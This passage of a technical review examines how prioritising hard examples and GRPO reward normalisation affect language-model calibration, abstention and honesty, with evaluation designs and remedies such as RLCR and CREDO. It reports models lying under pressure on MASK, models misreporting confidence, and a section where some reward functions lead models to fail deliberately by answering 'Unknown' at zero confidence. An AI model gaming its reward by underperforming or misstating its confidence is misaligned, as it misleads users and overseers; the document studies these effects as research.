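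With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can take forms other than overconfidence. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in large groups, the division in effect changes the training target. Each outcome's target becomes its true probability divided by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs, rescaled so that the targets sum to one. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and rewards vary twice as much when the first occurs as when either of the others does. The targets are then 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a flatter forecast in which the second outcome is the most likely. Other spreads would sharpen the forecast or shift probability between the less likely outcomes.

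In practice, Ye and colleagues found excessive sharpening when they trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search the news and forecast real events. With the division, the Brier and logarithmic scores both worsened as training went on, while accuracy stayed about the same. Most of the decline was in calibration rather than in the model's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

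These findings do not directly explain Ma and colleagues' result. Mathematics problems have fixed answers, and their model earned rewards for correct answers, not for the probability it stated. The division could still have contributed by giving extra weight to nearly solved problems, which encourages the model to move from 95 per cent success towards certainty. F-GRPO removes that extra weight, so it might slow the rise in confidence, much as focal loss does in a classifier. Plyusov and colleagues' main results don't test this.

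### Evidence on difficulty itself

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) is the study that comes closest to connecting difficulty with refusal. Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models with GRPO on questions about stories and general knowledge. If a model makes a false claim while reasoning, withdraws it and still reaches the right answer, the reward reinforces the whole text, including the false claim.

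To see whether models remembered such claims, Atmakuru and Goyal turned each one into a multiple-choice question and tested the models before and after the reward. The share of false claims that models chose rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 points for claims from questions outside the training set. Models remembered the claims they had withdrawn almost as strongly as the others. They also became 7.23 per cent less likely, on average, to abstain when asked about a rewarded false claim.

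The effect was generally strongest on the questions with the fewest right answers, probably because of how GRPO calculates advantages. When only one of eight answers is right, that answer's advantage is 2.65, compared with 1.00 when four are right, so any false claim in it is reinforced much more strongly. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be 0.88 and 0.50, a smaller ratio. F-GRPO with γ = 0.5 would increase the ratio from 2.6 to 3.5. Giving hard questions more weight could therefore make models remember more of their own errors and abstain less, but Atmakuru and Goyal compared questions within the same training runs and didn't vary the weight. Hard questions may also differ in other ways, such as how much the model knows about the subject.

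When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, the training signal is zero, so giving the problem extra weight has no effect. Li and Ng point out that a model which always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change it. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, about 92 per cent of groups of eight answers contain no right answer. A rule designed to favour hard problems may therefore leave the model's most confident mistakes uncorrected.

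The method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) gives more weight to answers where the model's confidence doesn't match the outcome, such as confident mistakes and unexpected successes. The method improved both accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code. But it also trains a separate confidence output directly, so the improvement can't be credited to the weighting alone.

No published experiment appears to vary only the share or weight of hard problems and measure calibration or abstention. Such an experiment would need to use the same reward and the same proportion of unanswerable problems in every run, and to control for how much each model learns. At a success rate of 5 per cent, two-thirds of groups of eight produce no update, so a model trained mostly on hard problems could keep its original calibration because it has changed less. Matching the total size of the updates, as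 Plyusov and colleagues did with their lower learning rate, would reduce this problem.

Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence supports changing the reward and the division before adding a difficulty weight. If the model predicts uncertain events, leaving out the division avoids a known cause of miscalibration with no added downside. If it answers questions that have fixed answers, including a small share of unanswerable problems in training preserves its tendency to refuse, but may reduce accuracy. An engineer who then adds a difficulty weight should compare refusals and confidence with those from an unweighted run, grouping problems by whether the starting model usually, sometimes or almost never solved them.

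## Testing whether reported confidence got better or worse

Ordinary training changes a model's confidence too, so a test of a priority rule has to compare a model trained with the rule to one trained without it. It also has to rule out other explanations for any difference, such as a smaller dataset, easier questions or chance.

### Three runs and one evaluation set

1. Train three copies from the same starting point for the same number of updates. The priority run uses the rule, the ordinary run uses all the data with equal weights, and the random run uses as many examples as the priority run but picks them at random. (A rule that only changes weights needs no random run.)
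2. Fix the evaluation set before training. Draw it at random from the inputs the model will face, and use the same prompts, sampling settings and grading rule for every run.
3. Measure accuracy, mean confidence minus accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE), Brier score and AUROC, both before and after training.
4. Repeat everything with several random seeds, using the same seed for all three runs each time.
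5. Split the results by difficulty and by the reliability of the test labels.

The random run separates the effect of the rule from the effect of having less data, which Tata and colleagues' experiment could not do. Suppose ECE is 4 per cent in the ordinary run, 9 in the random run and 11 in the priority run. Having less data accounts for five of the seven extra points, and the choice of examples accounts for the other two. If the rule selects again in every epoch, repetition also matters. Drawing a fresh random tenth in each epoch covers 88 per cent of the dataset after 20 epochs, whereas a priority rule may keep selecting much the same tenth. A further run that uses one random tenth throughout shows how much harm repetition does by itself.

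The grading rule needs to stay the same across comparisons because changing it can change the result even when the model's answers are identical. When Kim and Kang replaced lenient grading with exact matching, the difference in ECE between token probability and verbalised confidence shifted by 0.18 on average. Token probability was measured after a prompt containing only the question.

Chance affects ECE more than the other measures. Even a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE of about 0.03 with 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten confidence bins, and about 0.10 with 100 answers. A small group of questions can therefore look worse calibrated than the full set when it isn't. Mean confidence minus accuracy doesn't have this bias, so it is better for small groups. Using fewer seeds also makes the results less certain. With three seeds, the 95 per cent interval for an average difference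 extends 4.3 standard errors either side, compared with 2.8 for five.

The difficulty ratings should come from a model that isn't being compared. If "hard" examples are those on which the tested model had a high loss, they will be largely that model's own errors, and it will look overconfident on them even if it is well calibrated.

Wrong test labels can make a model's calibration look worse or better than it is. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, a model that is always right and always certain has an ECE of 0.05. A model that has learned the annotators' habitual mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them. It helps to report separate results for labels that several people agreed on, labels they disputed and labels nobody checked. For a disputed question, the fair target is the annotators' split, so if seven of ten chose answer A, the ideal probability for A is 0.7.

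### What one calibration figure can hide

Two invented models are each tested on 500 easy and 500 hard questions. Each model gives the same confidence to every answer within a group.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions: accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Easy questions: confidence | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Hard questions: accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hard questions: confidence | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Overall confidence minus accuracy | +0.10 | −0.10 |
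| ECE | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.175 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The two models have identical accuracy, ECE and AUROC, and their Brier scores are close. But a user who accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 0.75 would accept all 1,000 of model A's answers, 250 of them wrong, and only the 500 easy ones from model B, 50 of them wrong.

Model B is also easier to correct than model A. Adding 0.10 to each of model B's reported confidences makes it perfectly calibrated. Subtracting 0.10 from each of model A's leaves its ECE at 0.10, because the model becomes underconfident on easy questions and stays overconfident on hard ones. Detecting this pattern requires splitting the results by difficulty, because the overall gap only shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on average.

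### When a lower ECE is not an improvement

Almost any method will seem to improve calibration if the starting model is very overconfident. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time and always reports 0.95, so its ECE is 0.25. If training lowers every report to 0.50, ECE falls to 0.20, although the model is now badly underconfident and still reports the same confidence for right and wrong answers. Calibrating the starting model first, as Sumit and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

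Higher accuracy can also lower ECE without any change in how the model reports confidence. If a model always reports 0.95 and its accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, its ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) control for this in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* by reweighting the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. Lowering a model's accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent means weighting each right answer by 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, and each wrong one by 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. The next table applies this to two invented runs.

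| | Ordinary run | Priority run |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Mean confidence, right answers | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Mean confidence, wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Overconfidence | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Overconfidence at 70% accuracy | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The priority run looks better calibrated only because it makes fewer mistakes. It is more confident than the ordinary run on the mistakes it still makes.

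Such reversals are common. In 120 comparisons of large with small models, or of models with and without step-by-step reasoning, the model with the lower raw ECE remained better calibrated under all of Yang and colleagues' accuracy controls only 28 per cent of the time. However, reweighting introduces its own bias. A model that reports 0.8 and is right 80 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet at a weighted accuracy of 70 per cent it appears overconfident by 0.10. Users therefore still need the raw figures to judge whether they can trust the confidence they see, while reweighting helps to explain why those figures changed. A simpler check is to compare the two runs' confidence on questions that both got wrong.

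### Comparing three kinds of confidence on the same answers

Calibration alone doesn't show whether a language model reports its confidence honestly. That requires comparing what the model reports with other evidence of its uncertainty, using the same answers throughout:

1. Record one answer to each question and grade it.
2. Measure the token probability of that answer after the prompt that produced it.
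3. Ask the question another 20 times, with some randomness in the output, and count how many answers agree with the recorded one.
4. Ask how likely the recorded answer is to be right, always in the same words.

The prompt used in the second step matters because it can reverse the direction of the error. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, Kim and Kang found that the average token score was below accuracy in 18 when measured after the bare question, but above accuracy in all 20 with the original prompt. Token probability may be of little use if the model reasons before answering. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that reasoning which already names option C biases the probability of C in the final answer. Each repeated sample should therefore include fresh reasoning.

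No single measure of confidence is best in every case. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probability in GPT-4o and two Llama models. But *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models trained by reinforcement learning usually do worse when they state their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that the entropy of the token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does.

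*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement between sampled answers had the highest correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence. But stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to withhold, with an average error rate of 0.30 against 0.44 for agreement. With so few questions, neither difference is reliable. On competition mathematics, the model got almost everything wrong, yet its stated confidence averaged 0.92. Only 3 of the 50 cases produced a usable figure for that average.

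### Telling ignorance from misreporting

Agreement between samples is not itself a probability of being right, so the analyst first needs a separate set of questions to find how accurate the model usually is at each level of agreement. Suppose its answers are right 25 per cent of the time when 4 of 20 samples agree and 85 per cent when all 20 do. Four invented questions then show the main patterns:

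| Question | Samples that agree | Usual accuracy at that level | Stated confidence | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a river | 4 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Wrong | Ignorance, honestly reported |
| Date of a battle | 4 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.95 | Wrong | Report at odds with the model's evidence |
| Writer of a song | 20 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Wrong | Mistaken belief, honestly reported |
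| Capital of a country | 20 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.30 | Right | Confidence understated |

An honest model reports confidence that matches its evidence, whether or not its answer is right. If the model guessed the date of the battle and happened to be right, a reported confidence of 0.95 would still overstate its evidence. One such mismatch proves little, but the same mismatch over hundreds of questions is good evidence that the model misreports its confidence.

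These tests can't show why a model misreports its confidence. It may be unable to put its uncertainty into words, it may have learned that confident replies earn rewards, or it may be misleading the user deliberately. The tests also can't distinguish a mistaken belief from a lie that the model repeats every time.

Training can also change how often a model's repeated answers agree, which is the evidence its stated confidence is checked against. Suppose a model now gives the same answer in all 20 samples instead of in four of them, while its accuracy on such questions stays at 25 per cent. Its stated confidence may rise along with the agreement. The two would still match, but both would be less reliable guides to whether the answer is correct. Testers can detect this by comparing accuracy and agreement with the starting model's and by rewording the questions.

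Kim and Kang also supplied an answer and asked the model only for its confidence in it. On average, the models' confidence was just 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one from another model. On questions they had got wrong, the models were about as confident in their own wrong answer as in the correct one. Confidence stated this way therefore carries little information about the particular answer.

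Abstention shows whether a model acts on its uncertainty. A good test includes questions the starting model reliably answers correctly, questions it never answers correctly, and questions with no answer, and it reports refusals separately for each group.

The test can also vary the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one and "I don't know" scores zero, a model maximising its expected score should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50 per cent. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. A model that reports 60 per cent confidence should therefore answer in the first case and abstain in the second. If it answers in both, its behaviour contradicts its reported confidence.

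### Separating honesty from accuracy with MASK

MASK, Ren and colleagues' test of lying under pressure, has 1,500 examples. Each centres on a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, such as a request for persuasive material. The model then answers three neutral prompts about the same fact, plus two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the neutral answers. A mismatch counts as a lie. Comparing the neutral answers with the truth gives a separate accuracy score.

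In the March 2025 results, well-known models lied on between 27 per cent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63 per cent (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so accuracy and honesty need to be measured separately. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the method is now more useful than the rankings.

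MASK's honesty score is one minus the share of lies. Evasive replies and inconsistent neutral answers don't count as lies, so the score can rise without the model becoming more honest. Suppose a model lies on 40 of 100 examples, is honest on 40 and has no clear belief or statement on 20. Its score is 0.60. If training makes the model less consistent and these counts become 30, 30 and 40, the score rises to 0.70, even though the model still lies on half the examples where its statement can be compared with its belief. A before-and-after test should therefore report all three shares. It also needs the separate comparison of confidence, because MASK doesn't measure whether a model exaggerates how sure it is.

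### Overconfidence in aligned models

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. Overconfidence was greatest on hard material such as logic puzzles, while most models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. The researchers excluded 54 replies such as "maybe" and "I'm not sure", and kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form.

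In one study, researchers varied difficulty without changing the subject by asking each model to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The model then stated its confidence that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and official life tables gave the actual probability. At one year, the models' average confidence was 34 per cent, while the actual probability was 10 per cent. At 20 years, their average confidence was 81 per cent, while the actual probability was 92 per cent. Confidence changed less than accuracy did as the task got harder. Prioritising high-loss examples could therefore seem to cause overconfidence only because the evaluation after training used harder questions.

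Reasoning models were much better calibrated on this task than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.15, although their guesses were only slightly better.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. On average, instruction tuning and the chat format together raised accuracy from 68 to 73 per cent and expected calibration error (ECE) from 6 to 22 per cent. The tuned models also judged answers that appeared either as their own reply or in the user's message. They were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage and by 27 when they chose a phrase such as "very high".

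The answer was the same in both cases, so the extra confidence cannot reflect better evidence. Moving the answer into the user's message also lowered ECE, but this is weaker evidence of better calibration than it seems, because the study scored confidence in all four options for each question. Three of the four were wrong, so almost any general drop in confidence would have lowered ECE.

Numerical tests also don't measure how people read ordinary replies. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found that 15 per cent of GPT-4o's answers containing near-certain phrases were wrong. They also cite evidence that people trust answers with no expression of confidence even more than emphatic ones. An evaluation should therefore include replies given without asking the model how sure it is.

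### Guessing rates in autumn 2026

The most direct public figures for the newest models are about guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that evaluates AI models. Artificial Analysis (2025) defines its "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, so the rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't give the right answer.

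In November 2026, the rate was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score on the same test. That score rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not abstentions, so it doesn't by itself show how often a model guesses.

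The guessing rate measures a model's tendency to guess, not its calibration. A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong answers. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and guesses on half the rest gives 20 wrong answers, while one that gets 20 right and guesses on 30 per cent of the rest gives 24. The rate also doesn't distinguish a guess with a 45 per cent chance of being right from a blind one, or show how often a model declined a question it could have answered.

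Guessing can change sharply while knowledge barely does. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. These figures aren't directly comparable with the November ones, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Successive models can differ in size, data, rewards and instructions all at once, so the published rates cannot show whether prioritising hard examples made any of these models more or less willing to guess.

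## Correcting confidence during or after prioritised training

If tests show that a model trained on prioritised examples is miscalibrated, an engineer can rescale its probabilities or change how it is trained. Rescaling takes little compute and doesn't change the model's answers, so it makes sense to try it first, but it corrects only some calibration errors.

### Fitting a temperature on the right data

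A single temperature usually corrects confidence that is too extreme or too flat by a similar proportion across all inputs. The data used to fit it must resemble the questions users will ask, so it should not be the examples that the priority rule favoured.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80 right. Fitting a temperature on those questions gives 1.6, which lowers the confidence to 0.8 and matches the model's accuracy. If the engineer instead fits it on examples chosen by the training sampler, which keeps each example with probability 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct answer, the sample will contain on average 8 of the 80 right answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. The model then appears to be right only 31 per cent of the time. No temperature can lower the confidence in the preferred of two answers below 0.5, so the fitted temperature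 grows without limit and the confidence approaches 0.5 on every question. Even a milder rule that counted each wrong answer twice would give a temperature of 3.2 and a confidence of 0.67.

Fitting the temperature on training examples that the model has memorised causes the opposite error. The model gets them all right, so the fit pushes the temperature towards zero and the confidence towards certainty. If the only labelled data come from the priority sampler, importance weights can correct the fit, provided the engineer recorded each example's probability of selection.

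### Recalibrating without labels

Entropy matching requires no new labels after each round of training. Sumit and colleagues first calibrated their starting model with labels and recorded the mean entropy of its predictions on the test questions. After each round, they chose the temperature that restored that entropy.

Suppose a calibrated model answers yes/no questions with a confidence of 0.8, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.50 nats. Training that prioritises high-loss examples then lowers its confidence to 0.61 and raises the entropy to 0.67. A temperature of about a third restores both to their original values, and it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers.

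Sumit and colleagues trained a model on its own answers with focal loss. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.147 with the starting model's temperature, 0.094 with entropy matching and 0.091 with a temperature fitted on labels. For a larger model, with 8 billion parameters and trained on reference answers, entropy matching reduced ECE from 0.247 to 0.057, compared with 0.059 for a temperature fitted on labels.

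The method assumes that the model should be as uncertain after training as before. That was nearly true in this experiment, where accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. If training raised accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent, restoring the old entropy would keep mean confidence near 0.60 and leave the model underconfident by about 0.15. Entropy matching therefore suits cases where prioritised training changed the model's confidence but had little effect on its accuracy.

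Entropy matching is similar to, but simpler than, a method by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025). *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* finds the temperature that brings a tuned model's probabilities on each question closest to those of a pretrained model. Fitting on every question makes the tuned model underconfident, because the two models sometimes rank different answers highest. If the pretrained model gives A 0.4 and B 0.6 while the tuned model gives A 0.95, no temperature can make B more likely than A. The closest match is an even split, which again drives the temperature towards infinity. Luo and colleagues therefore fit only on questions where the two models agree.

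On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, this cut the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7 to 8.6 per cent, while temperatures fitted on small labelled sets gave 9.7 per cent. The pretrained model can come from another developer. With Gemma-3-12B as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions fell from 21.2 to 7.0 per cent. *BaseCal* (2026) instead uses a learned mapping from the tuned model's internal states back to those of its pretrained version, and does about as well as labelled temperature scaling on two question sets. Both methods need a well-calibrated pretrained model, and nobody appears to have confirmed that pretraining with loss-based selection produces one.

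### Why rescaling cannot repair a bad ranking

With two possible answers, temperature scaling changes the confidence scores but not their order, so AUROC stays the same. With more answers, the order can change. Suppose one question has option probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, and another has 0.46, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18. A temperature of 0.5 changes the highest probabilities to 0.52 and 0.69, so the second question now has the higher confidence score.

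Changing the temperature may improve or worsen how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, because the temperature carries no information about which answers are wrong. If a right answer and a wrong one have the same option probabilities, every temperature gives them the same confidence. In Sumit and colleagues' experiment, entropy matching raised AUROC from 0.742 to 0.750 after focal loss and lowered it from 0.704 to 0.699 after cross-entropy. Fixing a bad ranking requires new evidence about individual answers, from further training or from a separate model that judges them.

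### Label smoothing in instruction tuning

Label smoothing counters overconfidence during instruction tuning. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target for the labelled token falls from 1 to about 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over the vocabulary, so complete certainty no longer gives the lowest loss. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, compared models tuned with and without it. The table gives their MMLU results, in per cent, after tuning on the Tulu 3 instruction mixture.

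| Model | ECE, no smoothing | ECE, smoothing | Accuracy, no smoothing | Accuracy, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.6 | 2.8 | 60.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 | 1.2 | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 34.1 | 2.0 | 53.3 | 53.1 |

ECE fell in all 27 combinations of model, training data and test, and accuracy never changed by more than 1.1 points. (Two models have identical figures in one of these comparisons, probably through a copying error.)

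Smoothing helped much less in Llama 3 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the last layer, which computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary from the hidden state, a short list of numbers. They prove that the lowest entropy a model can reach rises with the size of the vocabulary and falls as the hidden state gets longer. A small model with a large vocabulary may therefore be unable to become very confident, and smoothing can only lower its confidence further.

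Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this account well. It is small and has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, yet it was badly overconfident and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the cap on Gemma 2's logits, but by their formula a cap should make overconfidence harder. Mean confidence minus accuracy is a better guide than model size to whether smoothing will help.

Smoothing can also overshoot, especially after a priority rule that already flattens confidence. In a single run by Sumit and colleagues, it left a calibrated model underconfident by 0.193. In that run, entropy matching after smoothing gave an ECE of 0.102, against 0.081 for the labelled result. This gap was larger than for any other method they tested, perhaps because smoothing changes the shape of the predictions as well as their temperature. Smoothing also lowered AUROC in image classifiers, so AUROC needs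 checking too.

Smoothing also takes extra memory because it uses every logit. For Gemma 2 2B and 8,192 tokens, a standard program needed 28 gigabytes to compute the loss and its gradients, while one that Huang and colleagues wrote for the purpose needed 1.2 gigabytes.

### Paying for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can train stated confidence directly if the reward depends on it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* describes such a method, RLCR, in which the model writes an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

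correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong one earns 0 − 0.81 = −0.81. If the answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, claiming 0.9 earns 0.27 on average, while reporting 0.6 earns 0.36.

A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right scores p² on average. This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting the true chance that it is right.

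*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B. The training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers had removed some of these paragraphs. The other six question sets covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
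| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward plus a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar material is still poor, although it is less than half the figure for the correctness reward. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, RLCR cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy fell only from 72.9 to 72.7 per cent. Brief fine-tuning on written analyses of uncertainty before RLCR improved calibration further but cut accuracy outside mathematics to 43.8 per cent, compared with 50.9 for RLCR alone, possibly because the model forgot earlier knowledge.

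RLCR also prompts the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, which raises the average reply from 92 tokens to 249. Most of the calibration benefit comes from the reward. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, while the model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.34 even when prompted to write the analysis.

Newer work extends the same reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to give several answers with a confidence for each, which suits questions that have more than one defensible answer. The model's first answer was more accurate than single-answer RLCR's on programming tasks (48 against 27 per cent) but less accurate on medical diagnosis (43 against 55 per cent).

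### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

A small change to the reward function can make a model score higher by failing deliberately. A model that gives an answer it knows to be wrong, with zero confidence, is perfectly calibrated and receives no penalty. In July 2026, Tan and colleagues compared reward functions to see when this happens. The first three columns of numbers below, derived from their formulas, show the average reward for an honest report at three probabilities of being right. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence receives 0 under every rule, so a negative number means that the wrong answer gets a higher reward than the honest report. The last two columns give the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

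| Reward | 30% chance | 60% chance | 90% chance | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 | 20.2% | 2.0% |
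| Brier score alone, as a penalty | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by over half on hard ones. Some models replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. A priority rule that favours hard problems would make this worse, because it gives the model more practice on questions where giving up earns more reward than trying to answer. The effect also varied by dataset, with accuracy falling by less than one point on ordinary HotpotQA but to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

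The RLCR reward was much safer, changing accuracy by between +0.4 and −2.1 points compared with the correctness reward across four datasets and several levels of difficulty. But another reward that Tan and colleagues prove to be safe in this sense lowered accuracy on the easier of the difficult mathematics problems from 53 to 33 per cent, so the proof alone doesn't guarantee a good result.

They also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. Three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters mostly shifted in the intended direction, so an engineer could use such a reward to offset a known bias. None of these runs divided rewards by their standard deviation, a step that can spoil a proper scoring rule.

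### A priority rule alongside a calibration loss

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, published in September 2026, argues that numbers written as text are a poor way to train confidence, because models settle on a few values. Its method, CREDO, adds two reserved tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the answer, the model's confidence c is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of the two. Training moves c directly towards a target halfway between the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the average score of the eight answers in its group. If six of the eight are right, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. Using the group average makes the target less noisy, but it also makes the model's confidence in different answers to the same question more similar.

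CREDO then uses c to set priorities. The discrepancy is the distance between c and the mark, and each answer's weight is

1 + κ × (its discrepancy − the group's average discrepancy)

within limits of 0.5 and 2. Suppose a group has four right and four wrong answers, all with a confidence of 0.9. The discrepancies are 0.1 and 0.9, so with κ = 0.5 the weights are 0.8 and 1.2, and a confident mistake counts one and a half times as much as an expected success.

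CREDO's priority weighting depends on the outcome, and weighting of this kind normally distorts learned probabilities. But CREDO applies it only when training the answer. The calibration loss counts every answer equally, so the weighting does not shift the confidence target.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three runs. DCPO, Ma and colleagues' method, rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. The last two columns give each model's results on the subject it was not trained on.

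| Training | Mathematics: accuracy (ECE) | Code: accuracy (ECE) | Trained on mathematics, tested on code | Trained on code, tested on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.6% (0.199) | 58.1% (0.182) | 49.5% (0.315) | 56.4% (0.335) |
| RLCR | 68.2% (0.159) | 55.3% (0.075) | 50.2% (0.228) | 51.5% (0.170) |
| DCPO | 72.2% (0.217) | 57.6% (0.153) | 50.8% (0.330) | 54.8% (0.205) |
| CREDO | 75.2% (0.103) | 60.0% (0.064) | 50.4% (0.138) | 56.0% (0.117) |

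CREDO improved calibration on both subjects without lowering accuracy, and much of the improvement carried over to the untrained subject. But the comparison may be unfair to RLCR, because the version of GRPO the paper describes divides rewards by their standard deviation, which can distort RLCR's reward but not CREDO's direct calibration loss.

In single runs, removing the weighting lowered accuracy from 75.3 to 72.1 per cent on mathematics and from 61.4 to 57.2 per cent on code. ECE rose from 0.094 to 0.122 on mathematics and barely changed on code, so the weighting mainly helps accuracy. It also depends on good confidence scores. When the researchers kept the weighting but trained the two tokens only through the reward, accuracy on mathematics was 69.5 per cent and ECE was 0.262. Adding the weighting to RLCR improved ECE on mathematics from 0.167 to 0.142 but worsened it on code from 0.070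 to 0.104.

A simpler method achieves much of the calibration gain. An ordinary GRPO model had an ECE of 0.106 on mathematics and 0.125 on code when given a small extra output trained only to predict whether each answer was right. In both cases the confidence is a number read from inside the model, so users benefit only if the product displays it or acts on it. The certainty the model expresses in ordinary replies may not change.

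### Choosing a remedy

| Fault | Remedy to try | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence too extreme or too flat by a similar proportion everywhere | One temperature | Labels for a random sample of users' questions |
| The same fault, with no new labels | Entropy matching, or comparison with a pretrained model | A calibrated reference model and, for entropy matching, stable accuracy |
| Errors that differ between classes | A separate temperature for each class | Enough labels in every class |
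| Right and wrong answers with similar confidence | A separate judge, or retraining with a weaker priority rule | A second model, or another training run |
| Overconfidence after instruction tuning | Label smoothing, or CogCalib if familiar facts cause it | Possible underconfidence; AUROC needs checking |
| Old knowledge lost in fine-tuning | FINCH | Stated confidence may still get worse |
| Overconfidence after reinforcement learning | RLCR without division by the standard deviation, or CREDO | Longer replies, and up to about 5 points of accuracy with RLCR |
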